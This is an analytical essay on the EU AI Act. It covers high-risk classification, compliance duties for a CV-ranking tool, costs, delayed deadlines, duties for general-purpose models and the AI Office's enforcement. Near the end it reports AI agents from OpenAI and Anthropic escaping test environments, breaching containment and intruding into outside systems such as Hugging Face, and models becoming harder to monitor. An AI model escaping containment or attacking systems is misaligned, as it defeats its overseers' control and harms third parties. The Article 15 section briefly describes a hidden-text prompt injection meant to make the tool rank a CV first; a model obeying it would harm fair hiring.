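Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance, and the draft guidelines confirm that it does not cover car and home insurance. Because insurance belongs to essential services, one of Annex III's eight areas, the Commission could add car insurance if it showed that unfair pricing did comparable harm, for example by leaving people unable to drive to work. It could not add a companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, because companionship is not one of the eight areas. Adding the chatbot would require a new law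 from the Parliament and the Council.

The European Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must review the list every year. Annex I is harder to change. According to the Commission, products can enter or leave it only through changes to the underlying legislation.

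The Commission may add to the four exceptions or modify them if it has concrete and reliable evidence. It must delete an exception if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that providers classify their own systems and save money if they decide that the strict rules do not apply. The national authorities that supervise products can review a classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. For a small firm, though, the fine may be lower than the cost of compliance. The Act limits fines for smaller companies to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a firm with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €60,000. If compliance cost €100,000, the fine alone would not deter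 the firm, even if it were certain to be caught. The prospect of having to withdraw its only product would probably deter it more.

Detection is the weaker part of the system. A provider that claims an exception leaves an entry in the database, but one that decides its product is not on the high-risk list leaves no record. New York City's hiring law has a similar gap, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

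The main argument for self-classification is that approving every classification in advance would take authorities far more work. If 15 percent of AI systems are high-risk, they would have to examine six or seven systems to find each high-risk one. Most of the systems examined would be harmless, but their providers would still have to wait for approval. Authorities could get much of the benefit of advance approval by searching for products advertised for listed uses, such as recruitment, and asking the sellers of unregistered ones why they haven't registered them.

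Another criticism of the fixed list is that it will lag behind the technology. The teenager's companion chatbot, for example, could do serious harm without matching any listed use. An open-ended category for every AI system with serious effects would cover the chatbot, but the ten-person firm would then find it harder to tell whether its own product was covered. The Act's transparency duties and its ban on harmful manipulation can still apply to unlisted systems. The criticism is strongest for harms outside the eight areas, because the Commission cannot add uses there, however good its evidence.

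In September 2023, during the negotiations, more than 100 civil society groups called the exceptions a loophole that would let companies exempt themselves. The following month, Euractiv reported that the Parliament's own legal service had warned of legal uncertainty. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by keeping all profiling systems in the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's narrow reading, the exceptions would not cover any tool that recommends an outcome.

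A tool can affect decisions without recommending anything. The Commission would exempt a system that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. But if the system often misreads foreign qualifications, recruiters who search for a degree won't see some of the applicants who have one, and those applicants will lose their chance as they would if a ranking tool had put them last.

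The exceptions are also arguably too narrow. A company that wants to find out whether particular recruiters discriminate may need to evaluate them, which makes the tool high-risk. This could discourage a useful check on bias. But the recruiters are workers too, and a mistaken finding could lead to them losing their jobs. The company can still look for bias in anonymised records without losing the exception, although it wouldn't learn who was responsible.

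For the CV database, the Commission could make the exception depend on evidence. A provider could run a few hundred CVs with domestic and foreign qualifications through the system and compare the error rates. If the system misread 2 percent of the domestic degrees and 20 percent of the foreign ones, the provider would struggle to argue that it did not materially influence who was hired.

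## Meeting the requirements for a high-risk system

From 2 December 2027, the small firm that makes the CV-ranking tool will have to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act before selling it. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, these articles rarely set a number. For example, the tool needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the firm has to choose and be able to defend.

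### What the firm must produce

Article 9 requires a risk management system, in practice a file that the firm keeps up to date for as long as the tool is in use. The file lists the foreseeable harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates how likely and how serious they are, and records what the firm did about them. It must also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a manager choosing accountants with a tool designed to rank cashiers. Supermarkets hire teenagers, so the firm must also consider applicants under 18. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable.

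The firm must test the tool against metrics and limits that it set beforehand. For example, it might decide that changing only the name on a CV should move no more than 1 percent of applicants into or out of the interview group. If it tests 2,000 pairs of CVs and 60 applicants change group, the rate is 3 percent and the tool fails. If the firm had set the limit after testing, it could have decided that 3 percent was acceptable.

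Under Article 10, the data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The firm has to record where the data came from, how it prepared the data, and what it did to find and reduce bias. If it trains the tool on a customer's past hiring decisions, it has to consider whether the managers who made them favoured some groups. Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The amended Act allows this under strict conditions. For example, the firm can use sensitive data only if other data would not be adequate for the check, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

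It is less clear what the firm must show about the data used to train the frontier developer's language model, since the firm has never seen that data. If a system's development does not involve training a model, Article 10 covers only the test data. The firm could argue that its own work involved no training, but an authority could reply that somebody trained the model inside the tool. The written agreement between the two companies should help, though the developer may offer little more than its public summary.

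Article 11 requires technical documentation that would let an authority check whether the system meets these requirements. The firm must finish it before the first sale and keep it for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.

The tool must also record events automatically (Article 12). The Act specifies the minimum contents of these logs only for systems that identify people at a distance. A sensible log for the recruitment tool would include the model version, the instructions, the ranking and any change a manager made. The firm and the supermarket must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An applicant who first suspects discrimination after eight months may find that the evidence has been deleted.

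The instructions for use (Article 13) tell the supermarket what the tool is for, how accurate it is, when it is likely to fail and how to interpret its results. If a three-point difference between two applicants means nothing, the instructions should explain that.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the firm to design the tool so that a manager can understand its limits, notice faults, and ignore or reverse a ranking. The firm also has to help managers avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A screen that shows only the top five applicants would make this very difficult. Even with a good screen, reading 200 CVs at three minutes each takes ten hours, which is the work the supermarket bought the tool to avoid. It would be more realistic for managers to read a random sample of the low-ranked CVs.

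Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to define for a ranking, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The firm could compare the tool with experienced recruiters and report that 16 of the recruiters' top 20 applicants were also in the tool's top 20, but a tool can match recruiters closely by copying their prejudices. For security, the firm has to protect against inputs designed to mislead the model. An applicant might hide white text on a white page instructing the model to rank that CV first.

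### Assessment, declaration and sale

The firm also needs a quality management system (Article 17), a set of written procedures that cover the company as well as the product. They assign responsibility for testing, data, changes to the tool, incident reports and contact with the authorities. The procedures can be proportionate to the company's size, so a ten-person firm does not need as much paperwork as a large manufacturer.

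The firm then carries out the conformity assessment. It checks that its quality system complies with the Act, that the technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that it designed the tool as the documentation describes. If so, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU requirements) and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. No authority has to approve the tool before it goes on sale.

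Other systems may need an outside assessor.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems outside biometrics, such as recruitment, exam marking or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system that does not | A notified body |
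| Biometric system that needs outside assessment and is for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
| Regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. But where a product law lets the manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can do so only if it also follows standards or substitute specifications covering all the AI requirements.

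### How far this resembles a licence

In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, systems reach the market on the provider's own declaration that they comply. This is much weaker than a licence, because a careless or dishonest firm can start selling immediately and an authority may not look at its file for years.

The procedure shares some features with licensing. The provider must demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, so the authority does not first have to prove that the tool has harmed someone. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for it in the original one. Public authorities may not use a listed system that is missing from the database, so a provider must register such a system to sell it to them. An authority can also order a non-compliant tool off the market.

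Outside assessment of biometric systems is closer to a licence, because a notified body's certificate for a system listed in Annex III lasts at most four years and the body can suspend or withdraw it. Providers usually choose their notified body, as developers often choose their auditors, which tempts both to look for a lenient one. The Act reduces this risk by banning notified bodies from consultancy that would compromise their independence and by requiring them to tell one another about quality systems they have refused to approve.

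The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas through secondary legislation, but it has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Recruitment would be a reasonable candidate if early inspections found many firms declaring compliance without adequate tests. Until then, inspecting a sample of tools already on sale is probably a better use of scarce experts, because every provider would know that its own file could be inspected.

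### What the supermarket must do

The supermarket, as the deployer, must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to overrule the tool. A junior assistant who gets into trouble for departing from the ranking does not have that authority. To the extent that the supermarket controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. If it thinks the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the authorities and the firm or its distributor.

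Applicants have a right to know that the supermarket is using the tool on them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the tool can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons for the decision (Article 86). If the supermarket uses such a system on its existing staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand. Unlike New York City's hiring law, the AI Act does not require the employer to publish a yearly bias audit.

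### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The supermarket is none of these, but a city council using the same tool to recruit teachers would have to do the assessment, even if it rejected far fewer people.

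The council would have to describe:

- how it will use the tool in its recruitment process
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the tool is likely to affect
- the specific harms those groups could suffer
- how people will oversee the tool
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, in which the AI Office asked for comments on a draft questionnaire for the assessment by 15 January 2027 and invited deployers to test it on their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed version to the market surveillance authority. An online tool will help them fill it in.

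A common form makes assessments easier to compare and awkward questions harder to leave out, but it also makes answers easier to copy. The Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, and refer to any data protection assessment it has already done. This saves work if two councils recruit teachers in the same way. But if one interviews the top 50 applicants and the other only the top five, the harm from a bad ranking is quite different.

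The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which contributed to the template, has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments. But the assessments do not need anyone's approval, so the council can start using the tool once it has sent in the result, without waiting for a reply.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After the sale, the firm must collect information about how the tool performs and look for problems that its tests missed. For example, an update might cause the tool to rank applicants with foreign degrees near the bottom. Once the firm has reason to think that the tool no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its customers.

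The provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which can include unlawful discrimination. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025.

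These deadlines suit sudden accidents better than discrimination. A hospital usually knows when a patient died, but a pattern in recruitment emerges over months, and somebody has to decide whether it is illegal. The firm may also lack the evidence, because the supermarket knows whom it interviewed and hired, while the firm may see only the rankings. The firm could monitor much more usefully if its contract required the supermarket to send regular totals for each group, subject to data protection law.

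### Supervision and fines

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 they and the Commission began enforcing the parts of the Act already in force. An authority can demand the CV-ranking tool's documentation and the logs the firm controls. If the authority cannot finish an investigation because the frontier developer withholds information about its model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office has 30 days to provide the information it considers relevant. Equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, can obtain the documentation they need through the market surveillance authority.

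National authorities are still learning how to carry out market surveillance. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that governments compared their experiences of it at a meeting of the EU's AI Board in November. They have a year to prepare before the first high-risk requirements apply.

Larger companies that break the main high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A software company with €2 billion in turnover could therefore pay up to €60 million. The maximum for giving authorities false or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the lower figure is the maximum in both cases. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the company's size, its cooperation, whether it acted deliberately and what it gained.

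The Act enforces the impact assessment less strongly. Article 27, which requires it, is not on the 2024 Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends largely on national law. Each country also decides to what extent it fines its own public authorities, which are the main bodies required to carry out assessments.

### What compliance costs

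The best-known estimates date from 2021 and concern the original proposal. In its impact assessment, the Commission assumed that an average high-risk system cost €170,000 to develop. It drew on a study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, for its figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the same study to reach a far higher total.

| Estimate | Cost | Main assumption |
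|---|---|---|
| Commission: requirements for one system | €6,000–7,000 | Companies already do part of the work; customers pay for human oversight |
| Commission: verification of one system | €3,000–7,500 | Added to the cost above |
| CEPS-led study: requirements for one system | About €29,300 | The company does none of the work already |
| CEPS-led study: quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,400 a year | The company has no such system |
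| Center for Data Innovation: small company | Up to €400,000 | Highest set-up cost plus a year's upkeep |

Most of the gap comes from two choices: whether to count work that a careful company would do anyway, and whether to include a new quality management system. The quality management system is mainly a fixed cost. If it costs *F* to set up, and meeting the requirements costs *c* for each of *n* AI systems, the average cost per AI system is *F/n + c*. With the study's figures of €193,000 and €29,300, a company with one AI system pays about €222,000, and a company with ten pays about €49,000 for each. A medical device manufacturer that already has a quality management system would pay much less.

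If the ten-person firm sold €2 million of software a year, €222,000 would be about 11 percent of its turnover. That estimate is probably too high, because the study did not allow for all the simplifications now available to small companies. The Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 looks too low for a firm that has never tested its tool for bias or written down how it works. Nobody can check either figure yet, because no provider has gone through the procedure under binding rules.

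The Center for Data Innovation also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that this estimate applied the costs of a high-risk system to far too many systems, since the Commission expected most to fall outside the category. None of the estimates subtracts the benefits, such as preventing discrimination or avoiding lawsuits, so they cannot show whether the requirements are worth their cost.

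### The new dates and the missing standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect six days before the first of the original deadlines. The Commission had wanted the requirements to start once it decided that standards and other support were ready, or by the new dates at the latest, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

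The main reasons for the delay were late harmonised standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament, both bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

By October 2026, one standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, had been completed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its publication on 19 October. The standard will help the small firm organise its procedures, but not decide how accurate its rankings should be. The standard's legal effect is also open to argument, because Article 40 ties the presumption of compliance to the requirements in Articles 8 to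 15, while quality management is in Article 17.

The standard on risk management matters more for the recruitment tool. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported in February that a draft had gone to the Commission before public consultation. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a technical committee is helping to decide how companies should handle discrimination. The public has a strong interest in seeing how it makes those decisions. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

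### Systems already on the market

Many tools will remain exempt from the requirements after the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission explained in its 2025 proposal that a company could keep selling new copies of an exempt system as long as the design stayed the same. If the firm starts selling its tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, neither the firm nor the supermarket takes on the new high-risk duties that December. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

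This exemption spares companies from redesigning products they built under the old rules. It also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. A tool built on a frontier model will be difficult to leave unchanged, because developers regularly retire old models. Replacing the model could change every ranking, so an authority would have good grounds for calling it a significant change. A company that trained its own small model in 2025 could stay exempt for much longer. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply in both cases.

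### The case for and against the delay

In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. The best argument for a pause is that companies would otherwise have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or "acceptable" risk means, pay for tests and documents on that basis, and perhaps start again when the standards appeared. Large companies can afford to guess wrong, but a ten-person firm might leave the market. Unprepared national authorities could also have interpreted the same words differently.

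More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's plans to loosen the EU's digital laws that November. The delay means that for another 16 months, employers can rank job applicants with tools that the Act does not require their makers to test for bias. Companies that prepared on time also lose some of the advantage they paid for, while those that waited save money, which could encourage companies to wait before the next deadline too.

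The missing standards justify delay more in some cases than in others. The maker of a biometric system has to use a notified body if there are no standards, and a shortage of notified bodies could keep the system off the market. Notified bodies for regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The recruitment firm can assess its own tool with or without standards. It could already test for bias, write instructions and keep logs, even if it was unsure how strict an authority would be.

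Lawmakers could have required those basic steps in August 2026 and postponed the rest, or suspended fines for small companies that made a reasonable attempt to comply. Either would have protected applicants sooner but made the law more complicated. The fixed dates are simpler, but they leave the standards bodies, which have already missed two deadlines, about a year to finish before the Annex III requirements apply. Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications to use in place of the standards if they are late and none is likely within a reasonable time. It would need to start well before December 2027 for companies to have time to use them.

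## Applying the AI Act to frontier developers

Every frontier developer that offers a model in the EU has to meet the duties for general-purpose models, which the July 2026 amendment did not delay. A developer can also become the provider of a high-risk system, usually because of how it markets a chatbot, and would then have to follow both sets of rules.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

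The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses training compute as a rough guide. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, a threshold 100 times higher, so its chapter on general-purpose models covers many companies that are far from the frontier.

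The chapter applies to providers wherever they are based. Selling online access in the EU counts as putting a model on the market. Internal use can count too, if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The chapter would probably cover a developer that sold no access to its model but used it to decide which customers' accounts to close.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish the training-content summary. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of free, open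 models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25. A ten-person recruitment firm could not afford that much compute, so it can adapt a frontier model without taking on a model provider's duties.

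### Models with systemic risk

Systemic risk is large-scale risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through products built on them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 training operations, or of knowing that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model reaches the threshold, and end only when the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument. A developer that ignored the duties while it waited would therefore be in breach if the Commission rejected its argument.

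artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

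The article does not define how much risk is too much. Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, public bodies and campaign groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

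A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework defining, in measurable terms, how much risk it will accept. For each model, it then assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It describes how each could cause harm, tests the model, and compares the results with its limits. If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should release the model only when every risk is acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report justifying the decision.

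The Code leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. Suppose a developer decides in January not to release a model that helps untrained people complete more than 20 percent of the steps needed to make a toxin. If its new model reaches 28 percent in March, the developer has to add safeguards and test again. Having set the limit in advance, it cannot raise it to 30 percent after seeing the result, though it could have chosen 30 percent in January.

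Independent evaluators are supposed to take part in the tests. A developer can test without them if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is important because qualified auditors are scarce. The public sees little of the results, since developers have to publish summaries only when a model may be riskier than comparable ones on the EU market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk.

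The Code also covers management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Separating them matters because an executive responsible for both a launch and its final safety check has a reason to approve the launch.

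Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. By early 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had declined to sign. The companies that declined have the same legal duties as the signatories, but they must prove compliance in another way and persuade the Commission that their method is adequate.

Signing the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not guarantee it. Only a harmonised standard would give developers a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is a substitute until one exists. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. These advantages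 are modest for a company with a large legal department, which may explain why Meta was willing to refuse to sign.

### When a chatbot or its customer enters the high-risk category

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the developer of a chatbot marketed for almost any task would be the provider of a high-risk system unless it consistently excluded high-risk uses. A customer who ignores that exclusion can become the provider instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. The third rule would apply to a supermarket that set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

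The chatbot's developer would normally have to help the supermarket comply. Since July 2026, this has included supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the developer has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sensible developer will always include that clause, because it takes almost no effort and removes the duty. The supermarket would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

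The clause is fair to a developer that wants to stay out of recruitment, but it is harder to defend when a developer advertises its chatbot to personnel departments while its terms of service forbid using it for recruitment. An authority could argue that such a developer has not "clearly specified" the prohibition.

These rules apply to finished systems, such as chatbots. A company that builds a product on a bare model is the provider of that product from the start. It can rely on two other rules: the duty in Article 53 to document the model for companies that build on it, and Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, which has no exception for suppliers that discourage high-risk uses.

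Article 25(4) gives a small firm a right to an agreement, but little power to negotiate good terms. A frontier developer with millions of customers will probably offer everyone the same terms. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but they would be voluntary. The exemption for free software does not extend to general-purpose models, so developers of open models also need written agreements, although they may not know who has downloaded their models.

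### Who owes what in the recruitment example

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the companies involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The small firm is an integrator because it builds its tool on the frontier developer's model. The table covers the case where this model has systemic risk.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Supervisor |
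|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Provider of the model | Document the model for the small firm and agree on technical access; assess systemic risks; report serious incidents | AI Office |
| Small firm | Provider of the high-risk tool | From December 2027, test, document, assess and register the tool; monitor it after sale | National authority |
| Supermarket | Deployer | From December 2027, follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the rankings; inform applicants | National authority |

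If the tool ranked women too low because of a bias in the model, the small firm would have to correct the tool or withdraw it. The frontier developer's documentation should help the firm find the cause, since it has to describe the model's limitations and the type, origin and selection of the training data. But the chapter on general-purpose models doesn't clearly require the developer to repair the model. A bias against female applicants could harm many people if hundreds of recruitment tools used the same model, but it might not count as a systemic risk. Such a risk must come from the special abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can be biased too.

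If the supermarket put its own brand on the tool, it would become the provider even if the software stayed the same, although a contract could allocate the duties differently. If the frontier developer sold the recruitment tool itself, it would have the duties in both the first and second rows. The AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including certain Annex III systems.

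### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mostly through the AI Office. The European Commission explains that the Office prefers to start with an informal discussion about compliance. If that isn't enough, the Office may use its formal powers, which become more severe in stages.

1. **Information request.** The Office can demand documents and answers from a developer. Refusing, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can lead to a fine.
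2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. The request must give reasons and a deadline.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its general duties. It can also require safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
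4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission can limit a model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market.
5. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a corrective measure.

The Office may open a structured dialogue before the second, third or fourth step. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, if the developer of a model with systemic risk promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. A binding promise may protect the public sooner than a long dispute over a fine, provided somebody checks that the developer keeps it.

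The Commission's power under Article 93 to demand compliance covers the duties of all general-purpose providers but, oddly, omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic risk. To enforce those, the Commission would have to restrict the model's availability on the market, fine the provider, or require safeguards after an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is:

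0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in annual turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 percent of it, though any fine must be proportionate. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

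In the hypothetical race between two developers, releasing a model early was worth $4 billion. A €600 million fine would not have deterred the early release, even if the developer had been certain to be fined. Losing the European market might have, because withdrawal from it could cost far more than the maximum fine.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first serious case concerns an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, as well as intrusions by Anthropic's models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first intrusion with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

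In its first formal requests, dated 24 August, the Office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

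Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged them insufficient. This is some evidence that the Office examines what developers send it.

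The Commission confirmed the requests in November. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it had asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, contributed questions. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. At that point, the Commission was still on the first of its formal steps.

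The Commission could still go further after a slow start. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but they persuaded platforms to take compliance more seriously.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The Commission may lack authority over the incidents it is asking about. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disagrees. On 9 October she said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue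 AI?* (2026).

The Commission's best argument for applying the Act before a model is released is that Article 55 mentions risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the article covered nothing before release. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before a model is finished.

The lawyers can reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that an unreleased research model does not meet the definition. On their reading, a developer has no duty under Article 55 until it releases the model, and must then consider what happened during development. Although this fits the definition better, the Commission's reading is closer to the purpose of the rules, because a model that attacks a European company does the same damage whether or not it has been released.

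The answer may differ between incidents. If a developer was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the exclusion would not apply. If the model was unreleased but the company relied on it to provide a service, the Commission could argue that this internal use had placed it on the market. The Commission's case would be weakest if the company used an unreleased model only in an experiment. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. A law that regulated the developer as a whole would largely avoid this question, because the company's duties would not depend on the status of one model.

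### How close this comes to a licence

Unlike a licensing scheme, the AI Act does not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the Commission if its model has systemic risk, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. The Commission can withdraw the model from the market after release.

Before releasing a model, a developer that signed the Code goes through a process that resembles applying for a licence. The developer has to test the model, write a report and explain why the risks are acceptable, but it decides for itself whether to release the model. A binding commitment under Article 93 resembles a licence condition, although the Commission can impose one only after the developer has offered it.

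Withdrawal protects the public less than a refusal would, because people may already have used the model to cause harm. The formal stages could also take months, though Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a model is withdrawn. In an emergency, the Commission could try to act at once and defend its decision in court later.

Geography also limits this power. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but the developer could continue to train and test it in the United States. A withdrawal would not have stopped an agent in an American test environment from attacking a server in Paris. Withdrawal would work best against dangers from European customers' use of the model, and for those dangers it is a stronger sanction than any in the California or New York laws.

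### Checking what developers declare

In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market, if the information requests are not enough.

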